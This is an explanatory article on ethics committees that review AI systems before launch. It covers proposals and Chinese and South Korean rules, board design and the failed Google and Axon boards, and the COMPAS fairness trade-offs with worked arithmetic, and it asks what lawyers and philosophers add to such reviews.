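# Ethics committees that review AI models before launch: who should sit on them and whether they can judge real-world outcomes

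## What is an ethics audit before launch, and how does a committee carry one out?

In an ethics audit before launch, a committee decides whether an AI system is ethically acceptable before people start to use it. The committee typically reads documents and questions the developers, then approves the system, asks for changes, or rejects it. Some universities and companies already run such reviews, and China has issued rules for them. Several recent proposals would require a committee's approval to release the riskiest systems.

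A policy proposal from Dartmouth (2026) would have a new US agency send the highest-impact systems to an interdisciplinary board before deployment. Antonio Llopis, Gregory Prastacos and Nicholas Vonortas want expert boards, rather than a list fixed in law, to sort AI systems into the risk tiers of the European Union's AI Act. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (2026), they argue that nobody can list in advance what a fast-changing technology will do, so boards should decide case by case and let precedent build up. They point out that review boards handled the gene-editing technique CRISPR this way, though nobody had it in mind when the boards began.

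Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, ask AI companies to accept independent bodies whose decisions bind them. Both are members of the Oversight Board, which rules on what content Meta may leave up or take down, and they cite its record of more than 200 binding decisions. That record shows that a large company can accept an outside body overruling it. It is weaker evidence about launches, because a board reviewing a launch has to judge things that have not happened yet rather than a post it can read.

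AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* objects that developers with full access to their own models cannot predict or eliminate failures such as hallucinations (confident false statements), so it is unclear how an outside programme could certify a model as safe. The objection is aimed at government vetting, but it applies even more strongly to a panel of ethicists and lawyers who never run the model. Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *How Should AI Be Developed, Validated, and Implemented in Patient Care?*, reach a similar point from the case of a program that seems to beat human pathologists at finding cancer cells. They think that judging its test results properly takes expertise in AI, though they are not much worried that nobody can explain how the program reaches its answers. According to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, most researchers able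 to evaluate the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them. Sharma (2025), in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, would give the job to the engineers themselves, by licensing them as a profession and making them responsible for policing their own members.

The sceptics' argument has a limit, because a reviewer can judge that a known failure rate is too high without foreseeing every failure. But someone has to know the rate, and the committee needs good reason to believe it.

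### What the terms mean

An ethics committee is a group that judges whether an AI system is ethically acceptable. Its verdict is binding if the organisation must follow it and advisory otherwise. Binding power is rare, and *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) found it in practice only at Meta's Oversight Board. The paper also notes that even a binding contract cannot force a company to comply; the worst legal consequence of defiance is liability for breach. Under a British proposal from Policy Connect, an organisation's leaders would sign a "go/no go" decision before releasing a high-risk system, and organisations with more than 250 employees would also need an ethics committee to advise.

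An ethics audit is a structured review of a system against stated ethical criteria. It ends in approval, approval with changes, or refusal. Someone has to choose the criteria, and H. Mustafa Akyol complains in The Philosopher's *Your Sunday Read* (2026) that audits check whether a team has met its requirements but almost never examine why those requirements were chosen.

The model is the trained program, while the system also includes its interface, its users, the rules they follow and the setting they work in. A good model can be part of a bad system. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) describes public bodies that adopted AI without the data infrastructure, oversight capacity or legal clarity to use it responsibly, and argues that anyone who examined more than the model could have seen these gaps beforehand.

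Technical evaluation means running the model on tests and measuring its behaviour. In a non-technical review, reviewers rely on documents, interviews and argument instead of testing the model themselves. A committee can commission a technical evaluation from others, and then has to decide how much to trust the results.

### Where the form comes from

Committees that audit AI models before launch are based on research ethics committees, which review studies on people before they start. In the United States, these are called institutional review boards, or IRBs. According to Peaceful Science, the American requirement dates to the National Research Act of 1974, which obliged institutions to set up boards with the power to stop a study. In 1979, a national commission published the Belmont Report, which named three guiding principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm)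 and justice.

Institutional review boards (IRBs) protect the participants in a study, while an AI committee has to consider everyone the product will reach. The difference is partly legal, since US guidance tells IRBs to leave "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge" out of the risks they weigh. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, quote that rule to explain why many IRBs decline to review AI research at all, on the grounds that research on an algorithm has no human subject. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) adds that IRBs have no authority over harm to third parties and do not review what others later do with the findings.

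The World Health Organization's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) notes that health AI can go from published research to commercial product in as little as 12 months, so a risk that reviewers miss at the research stage can reach patients quickly. A drug usually goes through years of further trials after a study before it is sold. Some health AI studies also escape review altogether because they use only public or anonymised data.

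People had already proposed committees to fill this gap by 2019, when Jordan complained in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* that they were calling for one without seriously considering its design. Llopis, Prastacos and Vonortas would now extend the Belmont protections to a system's direct users, to third parties it acts upon, and to whole populations that live with its effects. That is a much bigger job, because a committee protecting 200 volunteers can read the consent form and the study procedure, but there is often no list of the people a product will reach.

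### One review, step by step

Suppose a team of doctors and engineers has built an alarm for hospital wards. Every hour the program checks each patient's pulse, temperature and laboratory results, and it pages a nurse if it predicts a dangerous infection. The hospital's ethics committee consists of two philosophers, a lawyer, a doctor, a nurse and a former patient. None of them can run the program. The procedure in this invented case resembles that of the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) at Stanford University, which Bernstein and colleagues set up and describe. However, the ESR reviews research proposals before they are funded, rather than finished products before launch.

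The review begins with an application. Stanford's researchers must describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, then state principles for reducing those risks and show how their design follows them. The organisers added the demand for principles and design choices because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The hospital team does something similar, and attaches its test results for 1,000 past patients:

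| | Infection | No infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Alarm stays silent | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

This table gives four measures. The base rate is the share of patients who have the infection (50 of 1,000, or 5%). Sensitivity is the share of infected patients the alarm flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of uninfected patients it does not flag (855 of 950, or 90%). Precision is the share of flagged patients who are infected (40 of 135, or about 30%).

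A team that reports only "80% sensitivity and 90% specificity" is telling the truth, but a lay reader will probably not guess that seven in ten alarms are false. Precision also depends on how common the infection is. On a ward where only 2% of patients have it, the same program with the same sensitivity and specificity would catch 16 of 20 cases and raise 98 false alarms, and its precision would drop to 14%.

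The committee can do this arithmetic without an engineer, but it takes the counts on trust. It assumes that the hospital correctly recorded who had an infection, that the team did not test the program on patients whose data it had used for training, and that next year's patients will resemble last year's.

The next step is the risk assessment. Schuett and colleagues use a standard definition of risk, the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The committee is well placed to list harms and judge their severity. In the hospital's case, ten patients in 1,000 get no warning, and staff may relax because the alarm is silent. Another 95 set off a false alarm; some of them will receive antibiotics they do not need, and nurses may stop responding to the alarm. At Stanford, at least two panellists read each proposal, one from its own field and one with a complementary view, and each scores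 their concern from 1 to 5. The chairs use the scores to pick out the hard cases for a meeting. But these scores measure the panellists' concern rather than the probability of harm, and the probabilities in the hospital's assessment still come from the team that wants approval.

Then the committee sends questions. For example, researchers on a Stanford project on sensing stress at work had acknowledged that oppressive employers might misuse the technology, and promised to take privacy seriously. The panel asked which design features would address the danger. The researchers listed measures to protect the data, but did not say what they would do early on about risks that would arise once the technology was on sale. The panel eventually accepted their commitment to explain the design's privacy features in every paper from the project. This is a real concession, but it does not directly restrain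 an employer who buys the product.

The hospital committee might ask whether the alarm works equally well for older patients, and who answers the pager at night. It then has to rely on the answers it gets. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can withhold or slant information, intentionally or not, and can bury an important fact in a long document. They advise boards to cross-check several sources. This is sound advice, but it is hard to follow for a committee that meets a few times a year.

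The committee can approve the project, approve it with changes, or refuse it. In its first year, the ESR considered 41 proposals. It asked all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every proposal. The panel formally only advised the funding programme, which made the final decision, but projects received no money until the process was complete. The lack of refusals alone doesn't show whether the panel persuaded researchers to fix their projects or was reluctant to refuse anyone. Approving the alarm also assumes that the hospital will switch on the same version the committee read about.

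Suppose the committee approves the alarm with conditions. For the first two months, the alarm must run silently, recording its predictions without paging nurses. The team must report results separately by age group and tell the committee before changing the threshold at which the alarm sounds. In Stanford's review, a team building AI tutors made similarly concrete commitments to design them for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them with diverse groups of students. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) would match the level of review to a project's maturity and its potential effect on people, which here would mean a lighter check for the silent months and a heavier one before the alarm first pages a nurse. Unless someone inspects the ward, the committee is relying on the team to follow the conditions.

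The last step is a follow-up review after the system has been in use for a while. An IRB's approval typically expires after a fixed term, such as three years. The ESR planned to re-examine projects annually using the researchers' own reports to their funder, so it would rely on the people most inclined to judge the projects successful.

Even an honest report may not measure outcomes. An outcome is what happens to people once the system is in use, compared with what would have happened without it. If the alarm correctly flagged 40 patients but doctors had already started treating 25 of them, it could have made a difference to at most 15. A report of "40 infections detected" leaves this out. To measure the alarm's effect, the hospital needs a comparison, for example with similar wards that do not have the alarm.

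### Who judges, and what they judge

This review can go wrong in two ways. One is that the committee lacks the expertise to spot a flaw. Suppose the program's inputs include antibiotic orders. It would then "predict" infections partly from orders that doctors placed because they already suspected an infection, and its test results would look better than they should. An engineer reading the list of inputs would have a fair chance of catching this, but a philosopher would probably miss it. A hospital can reduce this problem by changing who sits on the committee or whom it consults.

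Suppose the engineer has found the flaw, the team has removed it, and new tests confirm the figures in the table. No committee, whoever sits on it, can know before launch whether a tired nurse will still answer the pager after a week of mostly false alarms, because that week hasn't happened yet. The committee may be approving the team's good intentions, the soundness of its procedure, or a forecast of what will happen to patients, and each needs different evidence. What the committee is judging is therefore a separate question from who sits on it, and a hospital can get one right and the other wrong.

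## Which committees already exist, who sits on them, and can they stop a launch?

China requires many organisations that develop AI to have an ethics committee, and those committees can refuse a project. Some hospitals, banks and other firms have boards with similar power over their own systems. Technology companies' boards mostly advise, and two of the best known collapsed.

### China

In early April 2026, ten Chinese government bodies issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI, which took effect immediately. Article 9, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, ties the duty to have an ethics committee to the 2023 measures on science and technology ethics. Article 4 of those earlier measures, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), requires a committee at organisations that work in fields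 such as AI, medicine or the life sciences and whose research involves ethically sensitive areas. Other organisations may set one up if they need it. Neither set of measures defines "sensitive", so a company whose model looks for cracks in floor tiles can probably argue that it needs no committee. The Geopolitechs commentary goes further than its own translation supports, saying that every university, research institute and company developing AI must now have one.

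An AI project that may raise ethical problems for human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development must be reviewed, even if the organisation running it has no suitable committee. In that case, the organisation must hire an outside "service centre" to review it.

The 2026 measures require each committee to include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The 2023 measures also require at least seven members, of different genders, including some from outside the organisation. In ethnic minority areas, some members must also know local conditions. Members serve for up to five years and can be reappointed. Neither set of rules reserves a seat for the people who will use the system. The invented hospital committee that reviewed the infection alarm would not meet these requirements, because it has only six members and none of them knows AI.

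At least five members must attend a meeting, with the different kinds of expertise represented. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, a summary for European readers, mistakenly gives this quorum as the usual minimum size of a committee. The committee can invite outside advisers, who have no vote.

The 2026 measures set no voting threshold, so the 2023 rule applies: a decision needs two-thirds of the members present. If three engineers, an ethicist and a lawyer attend, approval takes four votes, so the ethicist and the lawyer can block a project together. If a fourth engineer attends, approval still takes four votes, so the engineers can approve the project without the other two. The rules guarantee that an ethicist attends, but they give the ethicist little power unless some of the engineers agree.

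The project's leader applies by submitting a plan, a risk assessment and a signed promise to follow ethical rules. The plan must cover how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the team will test the system, and who is expected to use it. The committee judges the application against six criteria, including human well-being and privacy, and normally has 30 days to approve it, approve it with changes, or refuse it. An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal to the same committee.

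Projects whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, and small changes to approved work, can get a quicker review. The chair picks two or more members to do it, and they don't have to come from different fields. If any reviewer has doubts, or the reviewers disagree, the case goes to a full meeting.

These committees review research or development activities, so even a university experiment that will never become a product can need approval. The application comes long before any launch. The model may not have been trained yet, in which case the committee has a testing plan to review rather than test results. The project's leader must report any later change in the risks, and the committee must check on approved work at intervals, but neither duty amounts to a new decision on the finished system just before people start using it.

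Three kinds of work need a second opinion from experts whom the government convenes:

- systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can sway public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that put safety or health at risk

The hospital's alarm probably isn't on this list, because it pages a nurse who then decides what to do, but a version that ordered antibiotics by itself probably would be.

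For listed work, the organisation's own committee reviews the project first. If it approves, the organisation applies to a ministry or provincial authority, which assembles a panel of at least five experts, including specialists in the field and people from areas such as ethics and law. Nobody who sat on the organisation's committee can take part. The panel has 30 days to check whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and needs two-thirds of all its members to agree. It can ask the researchers for explanations, but the rules do not require it to test the system. The organisation's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion.

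Article 26 waives this step for listed work that the state already requires to be registered or approved, as with generative AI and recommendation algorithms, if that process also checks ethical compliance. *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (工业和信息化部科技司, 2026), an official explanation of the measures by the industry ministry's science department, presents the waiver as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The waiver may also mean that some of the most widely used products, such as public chatbots, never reach an independent ethics panel. Their makers would still need approval from their own committees, and the regulator would still check the products.

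On paper, a Chinese committee can stop a project well before launch, because its refusal has legal force. The 2023 measures allow punishment for starting work without approval, going beyond what a committee approved, or obtaining approval by fraud. The 2026 measures create no penalties of their own, SESEC notes, and rely on existing laws on cybersecurity, data and scientific research.

Committees might not do so, since each one depends on the organisation it reviews for its staff, offices and money. Under the rules, organisations are to protect the committee's independence and register its membership on a national platform. Many organisations may not have set up a committee yet. In May 2026 the ministry began a pilot programme in selected provinces, and according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), its tasks include helping organisations to do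 this.

### South Korea

South Korean law does not generally require a company to have an AI committee, though it may set one up voluntarily (Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026*, 2026, a guide for lawyers). The country's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, and Article 28 of the amended text covers "private-sector self-regulatory AI ethics committees" (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). The summary in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) describes the Act as encouraging such committees.

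김 (2025), a Yonsei University researcher, writes in *헬스케어 생성형 인공지능 연구에 대한 기관생명윤리위원회의 역할과 생명윤리법 개정 방향* that these committees are meant to check that an organisation follows ethical principles, investigate safety problems and human rights violations, and supervise procedures and results. The government published its national principles, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (관계부처 합동, 2026), on 21 August 2026, so a committee formed when the Act took effect had to wait seven months for them.

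The Act's compulsory duties fall on the business. A company that offers "high-impact" AI, such as a medical device or a system for assessing loans, must manage the system's risks and keep people in charge of it, whether or not the company has an ethics committee. A Korean company could therefore comply with the Act and launch a high-impact system that no ethics committee has seen.

Hospitals already have research ethics committees, and 김 worries that they could end up with two bodies doing much the same work. 김 proposes giving the new role to the existing committees and changing the law to widen what they may examine. To show why the change is needed, 김 invents a case in which a hospital group builds a program to predict heart disease. A data board, whose job is privacy, properly confirms that nobody can identify the patients in the group's records. A researcher then finds that the program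 works less well for patients with disabilities and rare diseases. The group has already spent a great deal on the program, so it leaves the finding out of its report and launches.

### How a company can design a board

Outside China, companies mostly decide for themselves how to design their ethics boards. Schuett and colleagues divide the decision into five parts: the board's duties, its legal form, its members, how it makes decisions, and its resources. They base their arguments on existing boards and general reasoning, and do not measure which designs reduce harm.

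They list six possible duties for a board: advising the company's directors, overseeing model releases, helping to assess risks, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethical principles, and receiving complaints from whistleblowers. Only overseeing releases gives the board a direct role in the launch process. A board that only interprets principles might not see any products before they are released. Helping to assess risks can even make things worse if other teams start to rely on the board and check less carefully themselves.

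The board can be a separate organisation with a contract or a group of employees. A contract can make an outside board's decisions binding, and its members have less reason to please the company's managers, but they depend on what the company chooses to tell them. Employees can find things out more easily, including by talking to colleagues. However, managers can dissolve an internal board whenever they like, and its members may damage their careers by objecting to a profitable product.

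Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise, which is close to China's list. They also want diversity of gender, race and region, and proper representation of historically marginalised groups, partly because people with different backgrounds are more likely to notice a risk that nobody has seen before. Seniority helps too, especially on an advisory board, because executives are more likely to listen to someone whose standing they respect. Schuett and colleagues are warier of celebrities, whom a company may want for publicity, and of highly controversial people, who can put off other candidates.

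These suggestions are reasonable, but they compete for few seats. Google's former council had eight members and Axon's former board had 11. In 2023, Microsoft's committee had 20 and Meta's Oversight Board had 22. A larger board can cover more fields and take on more cases, but its members find it harder to agree. Even 22 members can't represent every group that a widely used product affects.

A board may also be unable to adopt a decision if its voting rules require too large a majority. Such a deadlock stops a launch if the company needs the board's approval, but not if the company can launch unless the board objects. A board that can meet only when the company asks cannot stop a launch if the company never calls a meeting.

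Boards also differ in how much time and money they have. Meta's Oversight Board had an annual budget of $20 million, and its part-time members reportedly earned six-figure salaries. Axon's board held two official meetings a year and paid each member $5,000 annually plus $5,000 a meeting, or $15,000 for someone who attended both. Members could talk between meetings, and a policing research group supplied staff, but two meetings a year is still not much time to understand a product well enough to argue with its developers.

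Microsoft has tried to deal with the knowledge problem by regularly inviting engineers to the working groups of its AETHER committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), which advised the company's leadership. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had an internal committee that played a key part in deciding how to release AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures. Both committees were close enough to the work to influence it, but they also had the weaknesses of internal committees.

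### Eight boards in practice

Companies rarely publish how their committees work, so Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort promised anonymity to the people they interviewed for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024). They contacted 35 people who worked with AI or data science and interviewed 17 of them between July and September 2023. Eight came from industry, and three each from universities, government and nonprofits. They chose people with practical experience over executives and marketing staff.

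Eight of the 17 had a board that reviewed algorithms, and they described it in some detail:

| Sector | Who sat on the board | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, industry and nonprofit representatives | None |
| Technology | At least one person with a technical background and one with a sociotechnical background | None |
| Health | One-third from leadership, such as a lead data scientist or director | Yes, by majority vote |
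| Health | Experts in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and clinical care | Yes, by unanimous vote |
| Health | A regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader, with others as needed | Yes, the co-chairs decide |
| Health | Clinicians | None |
| Finance (two boards) | Model risk officers, with advice from data scientists | Yes, by consensus |

Five of the eight boards could stop a system, and all five were in health or finance. Only one board's description explicitly lists ethics expertise, though another board could call in a health equity specialist. The two finance boards were made up of people who regularly deal with the risk of faulty models. None of the descriptions mentions a seat for patients or customers.

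This is some evidence that a board can have power without looking much like the panel of philosophers, lawyers and users that people often imagine. Banks already had procedures for checking models before relying on them, and AI could go through the same ones. Ten of the 17 interviewees said that internal oversight of AI succeeds when it fits into existing institutions. Six mentioned support from leadership, and the researchers paraphrase one interviewee's view as "If your boss cares, you care." Six mentioned developers who were open to oversight, and six mentioned an existing culture of regulation.

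The most common obstacle was money, which 13 people mentioned. Seven of them saw oversight as a cost to the business because it slows development. A bank could approve a low-risk model almost instantly and a complex one in two weeks to a month, while one health organisation could take more than a year. Two boards that relied on volunteers had more than they needed, but another struggled to finish reviews on time because its members had to put their other jobs first.

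None of the interviewees thought research ethics committees could do this work alone. Besides the gaps in what these committees review, interviewees pointed out that they were never designed to monitor a product for years. This suggests that giving hospital committees the job without changing their powers would achieve little, though it doesn't quite refute 김, who wants to change the law so that they can do more.

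The study can't show that any of these boards prevented harm. The factors above are those that participants believed had helped, and the 17 participants, recruited through conferences, social media and personal contacts, are not a representative sample. Nearly all of them found it hard to define success. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, and one finance board counted the absence of public failures. By that last measure, a board that did nothing could count as successful if no failure became public. The number of systems a board stopped or changed, along with a description of what was wrong with them, would be more useful. Two interviewees said they wanted to start counting the mistakes that reviews caught.

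### Google and Axon

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times a year and publish a report on their discussions. Employees petitioned to remove two controversial members, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, publicly resigned. Google shut the council down a week after announcing it.

Schuett and colleagues treat this as a failure in how members were chosen, and suggest having a separate committee with enough time and expertise choose the first members. That might have helped, but it would not have settled the disagreement over whose views deserve a place on an ethics committee. A company that wants a range of political opinion will appoint people whom some of its staff find unacceptable, but outsiders have good reason to distrust a committee made up only of people the staff like. Since the council lasted a week,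 nobody found out whether eight people meeting four times a year could have given Google useful advice.

The AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board at Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, got much further. It ran for three years and published two annual reports. Then, in June 2022, without consulting the board, Axon announced a plan to develop drones armed with Tasers for use in schools, and nine of the 11 members resigned.

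The nine had relevant knowledge. They included the law professors Barry Friedman, Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, and Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy. A board like that could have asked who would fly the drone, what would happen if it misidentified a child as an attacker, and whether a weapon built for school shootings would stay in schools. The board's expertise had no effect on the announcement because Axon didn't ask for it, and adding an engineer, a teacher or a better philosopher wouldn't have changed that.

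Later in 2022, Axon announced a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, with 11 members in the United States and seven in Britain. It gives feedback on a limited number of products. That limit matters because a company can bypass a board by choosing which products the board sees.

### Would a veto help?

The obvious remedy is to require the board's approval before launch. Axon would then have had to break its own rules to go ahead with the drone without the members' consent. Six of Hadley's interviewees named enforcing responsibility as a challenge, and it was a particular problem where boards could not stop a system.

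But a veto also changes whom a company will appoint. An outspoken critic on an advisory board can embarrass an executive, but one with a vote on whether a product ships could cost the company a year's revenue. The executive therefore has an incentive to choose someone less inclined to block a launch, who may be just as well qualified. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to resist a binding board because it would reduce their power. A company that can't avoid having one can still protect itself by appointing agreeable members.

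It is hard to say how often this happens. The five boards in Hadley's study that could stop a system drew largely on people with operational, technical or risk-management roles. That fits the objection, but it would also be expected if those people were the best at finding faults in models. Refusal rates would help distinguish the two explanations, though a low rate could also mean that developers had learned to fix problems before applying.

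Taking appointments away from the company would weaken the incentive. A formation committee chose the first members of Meta's Oversight Board, and a committee of the board selects new ones. In China, a public authority assembles the expert panels and bars members of the original committee from joining. That makes a panel less dependent on the company but more dependent on the government, which may have its own reasons to want a product approved. For AI work that isn't on the list, the organisation's own committee makes the final decision.

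A company could also commit not to announce a product in an agreed category until the board has given its opinion in writing, and to publish that opinion if it goes ahead against the board's advice. This duty would be weaker than a veto but harder to evade. Executives would have less to fear from a critical member than under a veto, so they would have less reason to keep critics off the board. Axon could still have chosen to build the drone, but it would have had to hear the board's objections before announcing it, and the public could have read them.

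## What can philosophers and lawyers judge that engineers cannot?

At least three of the nine people who left Axon's ethics board over the Taser drone were law professors. Lawyers can contribute to a launch decision because it involves choices between values, which no measurement can settle. Engineers can make these choices too, and often do so without noticing, but their training doesn't make their answers better than other people's.

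### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

Some American courts use COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica reporters found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races, since about the same share of black and white defendants who received one did reoffend.

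Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides had their numbers right. An identity links the two:

FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × TPR

Three of these measures appeared in the hospital example. Here p is the base rate of reoffending within a group, PPV (positive predictive value) is precision, and TPR (true positive rate) is sensitivity. FPR (false positive rate) is the false alarm rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the program flags.

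The identity follows from counting. With a base rate of 0.5, 500 of 1,000 people reoffend. If precision and sensitivity are both 0.8, the program flags 400 of those 500, and these 400 are 80% of everyone it flags. It therefore flags 500 people, 100 of them wrongly. Those 100 are among the 500 people who don't reoffend, so the false alarm rate is 20%.

A second group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 0.2, and the program's precision and sensitivity are the same as before. It flags 160 of the 200 people who reoffend and 40 of the 800 who don't, so the false alarm rate is only 5%. People who don't reoffend are therefore four times as likely to get a high-risk rating in the first group as in the second, although the program is equally precise and sensitive for both.

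An engineer can equalise the false alarm rates, but then something else has to differ:

| What the two groups share | Group with base rate 50% | Group with base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Precision 80%, sensitivity 80% | False alarm rate 20% | False alarm rate 5% |
| Precision 80%, false alarm rate 5% | Sensitivity 20% | Sensitivity 80% |
| Sensitivity 80%, false alarm rate 20% | Precision 80% | Precision 50% |

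The engineer could get from the first row to the second by randomly ignoring three in four of the first group's flags. The program would then wrongly flag 25 people instead of 100, but miss 400 reoffenders instead of 100. The third row requires wrongly flagging 160 people in the second group instead of 40, which makes that group worse off and helps nobody in the first. Someone has to choose which equality to give up, and they can't settle that by more testing.

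In the data from Broward County, Florida, that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a program with the same precision and the same sensitivity for both groups would have a false alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was larger because the program also flagged a higher share of black reoffenders.

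Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for programs that give a probability rather than a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- Among people given a score of, say, 30%, about 30% in each group reoffend.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

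A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires data close to one of those two cases. The theorem also applies to human judges, so a court that stopped using COMPAS would still face the same problem.

Engineers can reduce the conflict. If they raised precision to 95% and kept sensitivity at 80%, the false alarm rates in the example would fall to about 4% and 1%. A gap of three percentage points is much easier to accept than one of 15. But the committee would still have to decide whether to wait for the better program and whether a three-point gap is small enough.

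The argument proves that someone must make a value choice, but not that a philosopher should make it. Researchers exposed this conflict through mathematics, and a committee of ethicists might have argued about COMPAS for years without finding it. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend how to settle such conflicts. People with other skills have to settle them.

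### What a lawyer adds

A lawyer can rule out some of the options. In the United States, setting a separate threshold for each race could be unlawful discrimination, even if the aim is to make the error rates equal. In other settings, the law may require a particular kind of equality. Chouldechova notes that employers and universities may have to select equal proportions of different groups. An engineer who finds the threshold with the best test results may not know that it is illegal.

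Under discrimination law, a lawyer must also consider effects that nobody intended. A program that never sees a person's race can still treat races differently, because postcode, school or employment history can stand in for it. Whether the difference is lawful often depends on the reason for it and on whether the organisation could have reached the same goal with less harm.

This second question resembles the proportionality test, which European courts apply when a public body interferes with people's rights. Suppose a city wants a program to search benefit claimants' bank records for signs of fraud. A lawyer would ask whether the city has the legal power to do this, whether the search would actually find fraud, whether a less intrusive check would work nearly as well, and whether the gain justifies the intrusion. An engineer can supply some of the answers, such as how much fraud a random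 check of claims would find. But an engineer whose job is to improve the program has little reason to suggest not building it.

A lawyer can also raise liability risks that the rest of the committee doesn't expect. An engineer would see the infection alarm's two silent months in the invented hospital as simply a good test, but a lawyer would ask what happens if the program flags a patient, nobody sees the warning, and the patient dies. The family's lawyers could find a record showing that the hospital's own computer had detected the infection. The hospital might have a good defence, since nobody yet knew whether the alarm worked, but it should decide before the test begins who can see the predictions and when someone must act on one.

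An action can be legal and still be wrong, and the law often lags behind new products. A company's lawyer also represents the company, and when asked whether it may launch, may estimate the chance of losing a lawsuit rather than the chance of hurting someone. The two can differ because the people hurt may have no legal claim, or no money to bring one.

### What a philosopher adds

Philosophers are trained to find the premises that an argument needs but leaves out. In the COMPAS debate, for example, Kleinberg and colleagues describe risk tools as predicting future arrest, whereas a judge cares about future crime. Treating the two as the same assumes that police are equally likely to arrest people who commit the same offence. If they are more likely to arrest black people, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing rather than crime, and so does part of the resulting difference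 in false alarm rates. Statisticians make this point too, but a committee needs at least one member who habitually looks for missing premises.

A philosopher can also help compare harms of different kinds. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a future reoffender does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as wrongly flagging someone who would not have reoffended. If this ratio is c and a defendant has a probability r of reoffending, the expected harm is 1 − r from flagging and c × r from not flagging. Flagging therefore does less harm when r is greater than 1 / (1 + c). The program should flag anyone whose risk is above 28% if the ratio is 2.6, or above 6% if it is 15.

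An engineer who sets the threshold at 28% has implicitly taken a position on how bad it is to label a harmless person dangerous. The philosopher's job is to make that position explicit. Economists' estimates of the monetary cost of such harms are useful, but knowing the cost of a burglary does not settle whether the committee may harm an innocent person to prevent one.

The next step is to test for consistency. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that ratio applied here, c would be 0.1, and the program should flag only people whose risk is above 91%. A court that accepts Blackstone's ratio at trial and a ratio of 15 when setting bail needs to explain the difference.

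It may have a good explanation, since a trial can end in years of prison, while a high-risk rating might only mean an extra phone call from a supervising officer. Chouldechova points out that some risk scores are used to decide who gets help, in which case a false alarm gives someone a service they didn't need. If the same score is later used to decide who stays in jail, the old threshold is no longer justified, even if the code hasn't changed. A committee can spot this problem without running the model, if someone tells it that the use has changed.

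Philosophical analysis can also mislead a committee. The formula for the threshold assumes that every false alarm is equally bad and that harms to different people can be added together. Someone who thinks that the state wrongs a person by detaining them for what they might do will reject the whole calculation. A committee with one philosopher may hear only the theory that philosopher favours, and the other members may not realise that another philosopher would have told them the opposite.

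### Are philosophers moral experts?

A philosopher can help a committee see a choice clearly. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the other members should also defer to the philosopher on what to choose.

In "Moral Experts" (1972), Peter Singer argued that moral expertise is possible and that moral philosophers are well placed to have it. Reaching a sound moral view takes relevant facts, clear concepts, valid arguments and some effort to correct for one's own bias. Someone with training in moral argument and plenty of time to think should reach sound views more often than someone with neither, though Singer did not claim that this makes philosophers better people.

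David Archard argues that moral philosophers are not moral experts, because modern moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, the basic rules that ordinary people already know and live by (*Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, 2011). Even if only philosophers can develop these rules into a full set of judgments, Archard thinks they should not want others to defer to them, because people should be able to run their own lives and, in a democracy, make shared decisions. He rejects four other common reasons for doubting philosophers' expertise: that they disagree wildly, that nobody can tell who the experts are, that morality isn't objective enough to have experts, and that ordinary people don't take experts' advice.

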